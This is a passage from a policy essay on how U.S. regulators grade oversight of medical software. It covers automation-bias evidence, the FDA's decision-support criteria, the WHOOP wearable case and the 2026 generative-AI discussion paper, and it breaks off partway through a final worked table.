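Someone who rejects every output will catch every error but also discard every correct output. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A court that treated overrides as evidence of careful checking would therefore have been wrong about most of its judges.

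An invented example shows how this affects premise 2. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900. If it presents its answers as information, doctors go along with 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If it presents them as recommendations, doctors go along with 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Information | Recommendation |
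|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that doctors followed | 50 | 80 |
| Right answers that doctors rejected | 270 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 320 | 125 |

Doctors catch fewer errors in recommendations than in information, in line with premise 2, but with recommendations they make fewer than half as many mistakes overall. At these rates of agreement, recommendations lead to fewer mistakes whenever the software is right more than about 55% of the time. The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm would be 770 units with information and 845 with recommendations, so information would be slightly safer.

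Pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study similarly did better with either display than with none when the display was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Whether an airline should install either display therefore depends largely on how often it would be wrong.

### Errors in measurements

None of these experiments compared a measurement with an inference. The aids that supplied "information" mostly estimated hidden facts, such as whether an aircraft was hostile. The violence flags and the Kentucky risk levels were predictions. The evidence therefore concerns the step from inference or prediction to recommendation, but premise 2 also depends on people catching more errors in measurements than in inferences.

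There is some reason to doubt that people catch fewer errors in recommendations than in information. Laboratory studies of wrong advice usually give participants other evidence that would let an attentive person notice the mistake. Adam's participants, for example, could read the call summary and judge whether the man sounded violent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that whether people detect errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on what she can do about them. The type of output does not determine any of these.

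The reader of a faulty measurement often has little to compare it with. A nurse who sees an oximeter reading of 94% can't tell by looking at the patient that the true figure is 87%. She would need a blood test, and the reassuring number gives her no reason to order one. The cardiologists in the trial of ejection-fraction software could look at the moving pictures and correct the estimate. A family doctor who later reads "34%" in a letter can't do that, although she might well question a recommendation for a defibrillator if she knew her patient had other serious illnesses.

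Suppose doctors catch 40% of wrong recommendations but only 5% of wrong measurements. If both kinds of output were wrong equally often, recommendations would be riskier only if an uncaught wrong recommendation did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an uncaught wrong measurement. These percentages are guesses, and the true ones surely differ between a thermometer and a heart scan.

Premise 2 has moderate support where people can see the evidence behind an output and the comparison is between software that describes a situation and software that tells them what to do about it. Small experiments with pilots and simulated targets support it, as does the larger one with clinicians. Designers therefore have reason to be careful about when software gives orders, but the evidence is not enough to justify lighter checks on every measurement, particularly one that its reader cannot check.

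Regulators could also test how well people catch a particular system's errors instead of inferring it from the type of output. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which the people who will oversee a system monitor it for a set time, while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A hospital could add a few false ejection fractions and a few bad referrals to a test set and count how many of each its doctors noticed. Such tests are expensive, and officials might have to ask for new ones when the software or the staff changed.

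## United States device law: measuring software regulated, some recommending software exempt

American device law often regulates measurements more heavily than recommendations. Software that measures something in a medical scan or a blood sample is usually a medical device, whereas software that recommends treatment to a doctor from a patient's ordinary records may not be.

Most of the oversight burden comes from being classed as a device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker generally has to register the device, follow manufacturing and labelling rules, and report certain problems to the FDA. Many devices also need FDA clearance or approval before they go on sale. Makers of software outside the definition have none of these duties.

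### The four criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the definition. Section 520(o)(1)(E) covers software that supports clinical decisions, which is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram.
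2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

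Congress also limited the exclusion by risk. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The health secretary can bring a software function back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but developers rely on its examples to work out whether they need the FDA's permission to sell their software.

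For the hypothetical heart patient, the criteria nearly reverse the order of graded oversight. Software that works out the 34% ejection fraction from ultrasound pictures fails criterion 1, so it is a device. If a cardiologist confirms the figure and writes it in her report, another program could use the report to list the drugs, implants and operations that guidelines suggest for someone at that stage of heart failure. The FDA gives a very similar program as an example of software that is not a device, provided that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. Software that produced the 18% risk from ordinary records would probably be a device in law, but one that the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

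### Images, signals and streams of readings

The FDA's potassium example shows how criterion 1 works. Software is a device if it converts a laboratory instrument's electrical or optical response to a blood sample into a potassium level. Once the result is in the patient's record, it counts as medical information, and other software can use it without failing criterion 1. One of the FDA's examples of non-device software flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous for patients with low potassium.

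Software fails criterion 1 even if it makes only a simple measurement, such as detecting a heart rate in an electrocardiogram or measuring a nodule on a scan. But the criterion concerns the software's input, so some software that makes recommendations fails it too. A program that recommends cancer drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants is a device, whereas one that identifies suitable drugs from the reported result of an authorised mutation test may not be.

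Repeated readings can also turn medical information into a "pattern". A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. A practical reason to treat them differently is the number of readings. A doctor can look at one result and decide whether the software's suggestion makes sense, but software that analyses a reading every 30 minutes uses 48 a day for each patient, or 9,600 a day for a clinic with 200 such patients.

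The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. In its examples, it counts hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, and also five successive intervals between heartbeats. A hospital patient's daily blood tests apparently do not count, since software that interprets them and suggests several intravenous fluids is on the non-device list. A developer whose software uses readings taken every six hours cannot tell from these examples whether they are a pattern.

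### One recommendation or several

Criterion 3 comes closest to graded oversight, because the FDA is stricter about more directive outputs. Software meets the criterion if it gives a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", which the FDA thinks goes beyond supporting the professional's judgement.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), written by lawyers who advise device companies, compares this with the previous guidance, from 2022. The FDA then treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list, and it counted a risk score for a specific disease as such an answer. Software that recommended one antibiotic was therefore a device, which gave developers an incentive to add a second antibiotic that hardly any doctor would choose. Adding it might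 have avoided device status, but the longer list would have steered doctors just as strongly.

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is *enforcement discretion*, because the software still fails criterion 3 and is legally a device. The examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

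The FDA pairs most of its examples with a similar function that it would still regulate. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a public briefing by two FDA officials, lists the criteria that each regulated version fails. The table shows four of these pairs and a glucose comparison from elsewhere in the guidance. The first four functions in the left column fall under enforcement discretion, and the fifth is not a device if doctors can review its basis.

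| The FDA does not regulate | The FDA regulates | Criteria that the regulated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnosis | Also analysing the image to produce findings or measurements | 1 |
| Recommending a specific antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
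| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Suggesting next steps from a laboratory glucose result and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes | Checking a continuous monitor's readings every 30 minutes for low blood sugar and notifying the clinician | All four |

The second pair most clearly reverses graded oversight. Software can propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without FDA review, but it becomes a regulated device if it also measures the image.

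It is less clear why a policy for cases with only one appropriate option covers cardiovascular risk, which is an estimate rather than an option. Two well-calibrated models can also give the same patient different risks. The antibiotic example has a similar problem, since several drugs may suit the same infection. The guidance does not explain how a developer should show that only one answer is appropriate. The simplest explanation is that the FDA wanted to stop regulating many risk scores and single recommendations without saying that they meet the statute's third criterion.

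Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this approach lets the FDA withdraw its tolerance later. A company that builds a product around the policy therefore takes more risk than one whose software meets all four criteria. According to the National Law Review, the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind the 2022 guidance. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its reading of the law, but relaxed parts of that reading a year later.

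### Where urgency comes in

A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours fails criterion 4, because a doctor who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

In 2022 the FDA also treated urgency as a reason for failing criterion 3. The 2026 guidance moves the main discussion to criterion 4, and the correction on 29 January removed a leftover reference. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes little, since urgent software was already a device. But the move fits better with the new policy on single recommendations, under which the FDA overlooks some failures of criterion 3 but none of criterion 4. A developer therefore cannot easily argue that the policy covers an urgent recommendation.

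The guidance doesn't specify how far ahead software must predict to be acceptable. Estimating the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant is acceptable, while predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is not. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that a developer whose software predicts events within a month has no clear answer. According to the FDA, software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings, such as those from a wearable, supports "time-critical" decisions, but its example gives no time frame. The heart patient's one-year forecast from ordinary records is probably acceptable, but a forecast for next week from her wristband probably isn't.

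Short-term forecasts are quicker to validate than long-term ones, but the FDA's rule depends on whether the doctor can examine a forecast before she acts on it. Her review is more useful to her patient, but it doesn't show that long-term forecasts are accurate.

### What a doctor has to be able to review

Two of the FDA's example programs have nearly the same inputs and outputs but a different legal status. Both use a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of treatments. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs meets criterion 4, but the one that ranks treatments for depression does not.

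The chemotherapy program gives doctors the full study reports and a short summary of each study's strength. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient, explains the ranking and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient, so a doctor who doubted its first choice would have little information for checking it. Both programs produce the same kind of output, a treatment recommendation, but doctors can check the chemotherapy program's more easily.

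Training on a large dataset does not exempt software either. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It does not qualify for the exemption because doctors can't tell which parts of the patient's record it uses or what drove its recommendation. They also lack details about the patients in the training data and about any testing on separate cases.

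The FDA recommends that developers describe their method in plain language, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. In its 2026 guidance, it asks for detail suited to the user and warns against "information overload". Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this, because they thought the disclosures requested in the 2022 guidance were almost impossible to make, and companies want to protect proprietary methods. Doctors may also be more likely to read a short explanation. But a cardiologist who reads in a summary that a model learned from 100,000 records may still be unable to see that it has misjudged her patient.

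The criterion also concerns what a developer gives doctors, not what doctors do with it. A busy doctor may never open the study reports. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but it does not set a minimum share of planted errors that doctors must catch. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people can fail to notice that advice is wrong even when the evidence against it is on the screen. A developer could satisfy the guidance with excellent documentation and still have users who accept nearly everything the software recommends.

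### Why software for patients is different

The exclusion covers software that makes recommendations to healthcare professionals, but not to patients or caregivers. If the list of heart failure treatments appeared on the patient's phone instead of her cardiologist's computer, the software would be a device. The FDA gives the example of an app that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose. It fails criterion 3 because a patient uses it, and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. The FDA still does not actively regulate some patient software under its other policies, such as those on mobile apps and general wellness.

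Most patients have no training in judging clinical studies, so they are less able to check a recommendation. That explains much of why the law treats them differently from professionals, but less about where it divides the two groups. The FDA counts anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide healthcare as a professional, including dentists and technologists. A person who has managed her own diabetes for 20 years might be better than a dentist at spotting a bad insulin dose, but under the statute only the dentist counts as a professional.

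### Is the order sensible?

The FDA's brief explanation for regulating software that analyses images and signals is that such products "have been regulated as devices for many years". This history explains how the rule arose, but it does not show that the software is riskier than software that recommends treatment.

A better justification is that a doctor can check a recommendation against its source guideline and the patient's record, but can't tell from a potassium result whether the software misread an optical signal. One wrong potassium level could also mislead the doctor and cause errors in the programs that check digoxin prescriptions and suggest intravenous fluids. By regulating the measurement, the FDA protects all three uses. The guidance partly relies on this regulation, because it generally accepts results from medical devices as medical information if people use the devices according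 to their FDA-required labelling.

This argument is a better reason to regulate measurements than to exempt recommendations. A program given an accurate potassium measurement can still recommend the wrong fluid. It might rely on an outdated guideline, or on a treatment threshold that reflects a hospital's shortage of nurses. If the program is exempt, the FDA does not check it for such mistakes before it goes on sale, and the doctor may be the only person who does.

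Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if not properly validated. They also object that the FDA changed its policy without first asking for public comment. By contrast, the law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That is fair for software that analyses images and signals, but the change is substantial for developers of long-term risk scores, who no longer need to seek clearance if their software fits the FDA's examples.

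### WHOOP's blood pressure readings

A product that measures the body is a medical device only if its *intended use* is medical. A company cannot settle this simply by declaring that its product is not medical. Under federal regulations, intended use means the objective intent of those responsible for the product's labelling, which the FDA can infer from what they say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it.

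In 2025 the FDA applied the test to WHOOP, a company that makes fitness bands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature gave members a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. FDA officials met the company twice in May, and WHOOP argued that the feature was for wellness and therefore outside device law. On 14 July the FDA told WHOOP in a *Warning Letter* (2025) that the company was illegally selling an unauthorised device.

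The FDA's main argument was that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis, and it thought WHOOP's feature had the same intended use. It also pointed to a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range, and to a statement that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. WHOOP's website had promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA argued that the company's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, and that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

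The letter also argued that inaccurate readings could cause harm. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a man who has it would have little reason to doubt falsely low readings from his wristband, and he may think he is healthy. If his doctor then finds a high reading, they may both put it down to nerves about being in a clinic, a known effect called white-coat hypertension. He then goes untreated, and his risk of a stroke or heart attack rises.

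WHOOP rejected the FDA's position the next day. Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the feature helps people understand how their bodies respond to daily life, "not to diagnose or treat any condition". WHOOP compared the feature to tracking breathing rate, which wearables commonly do without FDA clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company said in August it would not disable the feature.

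In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the medical-technology consultant Blythe Karow (2026) criticises both the FDA and WHOOP. She argues that the FDA's theory would make bathroom scales medical devices, because weight is just as closely associated with diagnosing obesity as blood pressure is with diagnosing hypertension. She also notes that other fitness trackers use similar colours, and that the FDA did not say how many people were using the feature to monitor hypertension. But she thinks WHOOP invited trouble by using the phrase "medical-grade". WHOOP also required members to calibrate the feature with a blood pressure cuff, which is itself a medical device, and sold the feature in the same subscription tier as others that the FDA had cleared.

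Karow's comparison to a bathroom scale is a good objection to the FDA's legal theory. If measuring any quantity that doctors use in diagnosis made a product a medical device, Congress's exclusion for wellness software would cover very little. The comparison is a weaker objection to the argument about harm, because people can usually tell when a scale is off by 20 kilograms but can't feel that a blood pressure reading is 20 points too low.

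### The 2026 wellness policy

On the same day as the decision-support guidance, the agency published the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which revised its policy on low-risk wellness products. A product that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose can now qualify if those outputs are solely for wellness uses and it meets six conditions:

- It does not pierce the skin, and nobody implants it.
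- It does not involve technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls.
- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones unless someone has validated them.

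One of the FDA's examples closely resembles WHOOP's product. It is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help people assess their activity and recovery. The wristband qualifies as a general wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated and nothing about it implies a medical use. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that this departs from the position the FDA took in the warning letter and repeated in a safety communication.

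The FDA also changed how it treated the risk of a wrong reading. In the warning letter, it had said that estimating blood pressure was not low-risk, even for wellness, because an error could delay treatment. In the wristband example, it says the technology does not pose a safety risk if specific controls are absent. In another example, about exercise tracking, it acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk but treats the technology as safe if there are no medical claims. Removing the claims may make people less likely to rely on a reading for medical decisions, but it does not make the reading more accurate.

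The condition about validation could make up for this, but it is loose. At a briefing on the policy, Roberts and Deoras of the FDA said the agency has no specific requirements for validation. A company can do its own testing, and the FDA encourages but does not require it to publish the results. If the company doesn't publish them, the FDA may ask for a summary.

Under the FDA's draft guidance, makers of medical oximeters would compare their devices' performance across skin tones. An oxygen monitor for hikers can qualify as a wellness product without a prescribed comparison of this kind. Its maker might do the same study voluntarily, but a hiker with dark skin would not know about it unless the company published it.

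Under the guidance, the product also cannot name a disease, describe a reading as abnormal or claim to be "medical grade". If a reading is outside the range for wellness use, the product may suggest that seeing a healthcare professional could help. Roberts and Deoras give the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, the usual clinical threshold for a fast heart rate. A wristband can notify its wearer at that level that her heart rate has been high, but it cannot give the threshold, name the condition, or use colours or sounds to mark the reading as abnormal.

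Gonzalez and Newberger find this inconsistent. A company may show validated clinical values but not clinical thresholds, and it is unclear how it should choose a separate range for wellness. They also expect people to be confused by a device that tells them to consult a doctor without explaining why. The restrictions make the product less directive, but they also make it harder for the wearer to check whether the alert was reasonable, because the company can't show her the clinical threshold to compare with her reading.

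### Two purposes for one reading

The FDA closed the WHOOP case on 17 June 2026. Its two-paragraph *Closeout Letter* (2026) says that, because of changes to the product and its labelling and consistent with the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not list the changes or discuss accuracy, and the decision does not cover other products or further modifications. In January, Karow had found that WHOOP had dropped claims about "medical" or "clinical" grade but otherwise seemed to have changed little.

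The FDA also does not concede in the letter that the feature was never a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law excludes some wellness software from the definition of a device, while the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for other wellness products. The agency's wording about WHOOP reflects a choice not to enforce. The trade publication SGI Europe concluded that the test is now "intent and interface, not the measurement itself".

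A device's purpose does affect its risk. People who buy a band to improve their training are probably less likely to adjust their blood pressure drugs based on the readings than patients whose doctors told them to monitor themselves at home. For someone who never has her blood pressure checked, the alternative to an imperfect reading may be no reading. Karow thinks people who see warning signs will probably seek proper testing, but people with falsely low readings see no warning.

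The band's accuracy can determine whether it does more good than harm. Suppose that 200 wearers have high blood pressure without knowing it, and that 20 of them would have had it checked this year without the band. Half of those the band notifies see a doctor, but none of those it doesn't notify do, because they feel reassured. If the band notifies 60% of the 200, 60 people get checked, but if it notifies only 10%, 10 do, which is fewer than with no band. At these rates, the band has to notify more than 20% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure to improve on having no band, even before counting needless visits by healthy wearers.

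According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings. Those figures reflect substantial work, but a wearer can't work out from the size of the training set how many people with high blood pressure the band would miss.

The wellness policy follows the logic of graded oversight more closely than the decision-support guidance does. A wristband can display a validated blood pressure reading without FDA review, but not if it also recommends a change of medication. Karow quotes the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, telling companies that they could avoid regulation if their device or software was "simply providing information". That is roughly true of a wellness wristband, but not of software that gives a cardiologist an ejection fraction, because that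 software analyses a medical image for a medical purpose.

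## The FDA's 2026 proposal to rank AI functions by activity and by consequence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, models that compose text or other content in reply to open-ended requests. The maker of such a device cannot test every question a patient might type. The FDA suggested ranking each function on two scales, one for what it does and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale resembles graded oversight, but the potential for harm can outweigh it.

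*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal powers it would need. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices went from a discussion paper in 2019 to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. But companies may be affected sooner, because the agency can try out an idea on individual products. For example, the first plans for changing an AI device without a new application appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

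### Two axes

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a healthcare professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequence axis runs from limited to severe harm. The table shows some of the FDA's examples. The harm entry for the cardiovascular score and the activity entry for the poison ivy advice are interpretations.

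| Function | Activity | Harm from relying on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Varies, but there is often time to correct it |
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Action-directing information | Low |
| Strongly advising someone with chest pain to seek emergency care, or not to | Action-directing information | High |
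| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action-taking | Lower |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Action-taking | Higher |

The FDA assumes that clinicians supervise the last two functions about equally when it compares them. A needless antibiotic usually causes side effects at worst, although a few patients have a serious allergic reaction. A clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke came from a bleed. Simple graded oversight would put both functions above the advice about chest pain, but on the grid the strep function could easily need less scrutiny than that advice.

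Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices that considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, activity stands in for probability, because fewer people check the output as the software becomes more autonomous.

But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose an autonomous function makes one error in 1,000 cases and nobody checks it, while a supervised function makes one in 50 and the clinician catches 60% of them. The supervised function lets through eight errors per 1,000 cases (0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008), eight times as many as the autonomous one. Leaving the error rate off the grid is defensible, because reviewers would use the grid before anyone knows how often a function fails, to decide how much testing it needs. But the grid would then be a poor guide to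 which tested product is safer.

### Directiveness as a matter of degree

Graded oversight needs a line between informing people and advising them, but the FDA suggests there may not be one. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personalised or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, an app might tell a user that people with high blood pressure often benefit from eating less salt. Or it might tell her that her pressure has been above 180 since noon and that most people with her history go to hospital at this point. Neither message contains an instruction, but she would probably get ready to go to hospital after reading the second.

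Adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" to an output that directs action may not make it less directive. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), presents this as the FDA's view, but Crowell & Moring say the agency is still considering it.

The FDA would be right about most disclaimers. Suppose an app tells a man at 11 p.m. to take six extra units of insulin and to talk to his doctor. He can't reach the doctor before he has to decide, so the disclaimer adds no check. The app would be safer if it withheld the dose until a nurse had confirmed it, but the protection would then come from the nurse.

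### Measurements that users cannot check

The FDA is also considering whether to place measurement, signal-processing and laboratory-test functions higher on the harm axis, although they don't direct anyone to act. According to Crowell & Moring, this is because users often cannot independently verify the outputs. This is where the proposal differs most from graded oversight, which puts measurement at the bottom.

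Treating checkability as part of the harm is odd, though. If software reports a potassium level of 4.0 when the true level is a dangerous 2.8, the patient is in the same danger whether or not her doctor could have spotted the mistake. Checkability changes the chance that someone notices in time, which on Lenz's reading belongs with probability. Moving the function up the harm axis may lead to about the right amount of testing, but it obscures what a company could do to reduce the risk. Ejection-fraction software that lets a cardiologist see and correct its tracing of the heart is safer than software that shows only "34%", even though a wrong figure would do the same harm if she relied on it. A reviewer who thought only about severity might give the company no credit for the added safety.

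Patient-facing functions might rank higher because, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), limited expertise can make errors harder to recognise. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may also carry different risks for a generalist and a specialist, as the 34% does for a family doctor and a cardiologist. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers this focus on the user's knowledge consistent with the independent-review criterion in the decision-support exemption.

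### How the evidence would scale

Under the proposal, a function that ranked higher on the grid would need more evidence. The FDA based its approach on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. A company would first run benchmark tests on the finished device, not just the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten areas for these tests, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and coping with different dialects. A device would be penalised if it refused too many reasonable requests or acted outside its role. Companies would use only the tests that suit the device.

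The company would then confirm that the device works in realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods, from the least rigorous to the most:

1. Run the device on data from real patients after the event.
2. Run it in a working clinic but hide its outputs from the people providing care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have it deal with trained actors who play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
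5. Follow patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The first two methods can show how often a device is wrong, but not whether its users would notice. If a company wants a lower ranking because a clinician supervises the function, shadow deployment can't test that supervision. The FDA seems aware of the problem. Wilson Sonsini reports that, for some uses, the agency thinks it may be right to evaluate the human and the AI working together. The agency also asks whether companies should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which could be a delayed appointment or no care at all.

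The FDA has not decided how much evidence each part of the grid requires, so the maker of the strep software can't tell from the grid whether it would need a few hundred old records or a randomised trial. That software would also be hard to compare with an app that advises people about chest pain, because the software ranks higher on activity and the app ranks higher on harm. Covington points out that the FDA also has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or which generative AI functions count as devices.

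The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorising a device if the company monitors it closely once it is on sale, for example by repeating the benchmarks and having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs. Innolitics, which advises companies on FDA applications, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of people, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

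Monitoring makes sense for software that changes often, but it works worst for the measurements that the FDA is most worried about. A doctor who doesn't notice a wrong potassium level won't report it. A clinician who reviews a sample of results won't notice a wrong reading of 4.0 either, because that is a normal level. To find the error, someone would have to test the same blood on another instrument. If the FDA accepts weaker evidence before launch, it should be more cautious about doing so for outputs that neither users nor reviewers can check.

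### What the commenters wanted

The comment period closed on 19 October. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, in RAPS's *GenAI*, counted more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, made one of the most detailed objections to the grid. The Chamber supports using two axes and agrees that a disclaimer does not make an action-directing output less directive. But it complains that the FDA has explained only what doesn't count as making an output less directive. Without objective criteria and worked examples, two companies could place similar devices differently, and reviewers would have no common standard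 for deciding which was right.

The Chamber also worries about sharp lines between categories. If a small difference in how a company describes a device leads to a large difference in its duties, the company has a reason to design the device to avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants duties to rise gradually and doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial system of device classes.

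These requests are in tension. If the FDA adopted an objective rule that an output is action-directing when it names an action and a time, companies could predict how their products would be classified, but some would remove the time to avoid the label. A test of substance would be harder to evade but also harder to predict, so a company might finish its product before learning that a reviewer disagreed with its classification. Worked examples would help with both problems, although companies might then copy the safest-looking example.

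The FDA's proposal already contains part of the answer to the Chamber. The agency describes directiveness as a continuum, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the grid, by design, does not determine a product's risk class. Crowell & Moring advise companies to consider whether their outputs direct action even if they market them purely as information. But a continuum removes the incentive only if the duties also rise gradually. If reviewers eventually sort devices into four categories, each with its own list of tests, companies will still try to get into a category whose tests cost less.

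The Chamber also argues that a function shouldn't rank higher simply because a patient uses it, since an app that collects information for a future appointment is less risky than one that tells a patient to change her medication today. That is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but the FDA is concerned that patients miss errors. The appointment helps only if the patient still goes, and an app that wrongly reassures her may lead her to cancel it.

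*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups responding to the proposal want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in avoiding blame, but their argument raises a problem for the activity axis, which treats clinician supervision as a reason to rank a function lower. If doctors are poorly placed to evaluate a device, their supervision may not deserve much credit until the developer has shown that they catch its mistakes.

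The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, and Targeted News Service reports that Stanford's Mussallem Center for Biodesign also urged a risk-based framework. The Chamber also wants duties to match risk, so the dispute is over which features make a product risky and who has to prove that it is safe.

Similar divisions appeared when the FDA separately asked how to monitor AI devices in everyday use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices went on sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an earlier dispute in which the industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American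 College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

### The same model behind three displays

A company could design a product to avoid falling into a particular category. Suppose an app asks people about their chest pain and estimates the chance that they are having a heart attack. Of 1,000 users, 50 are having one. The model estimates a chance above 10% for 200 users, including 40 of those 50.

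The company can show those 200 people their percentage, a red band marked "high", or the instruction "Go to an emergency department now". Suppose 30% of them go to hospital if they see the percentage, 80% if they see the band and 90% if they see the instruction. Suppose also that those who are having heart attacks are as likely to go as the others, and that nobody whose percentage is below 10% goes.

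| Display | People who go to hospital | Needless visits | Heart attacks left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 60 | 48 | 38 |
| Red band | 160 | 128 | 18 |
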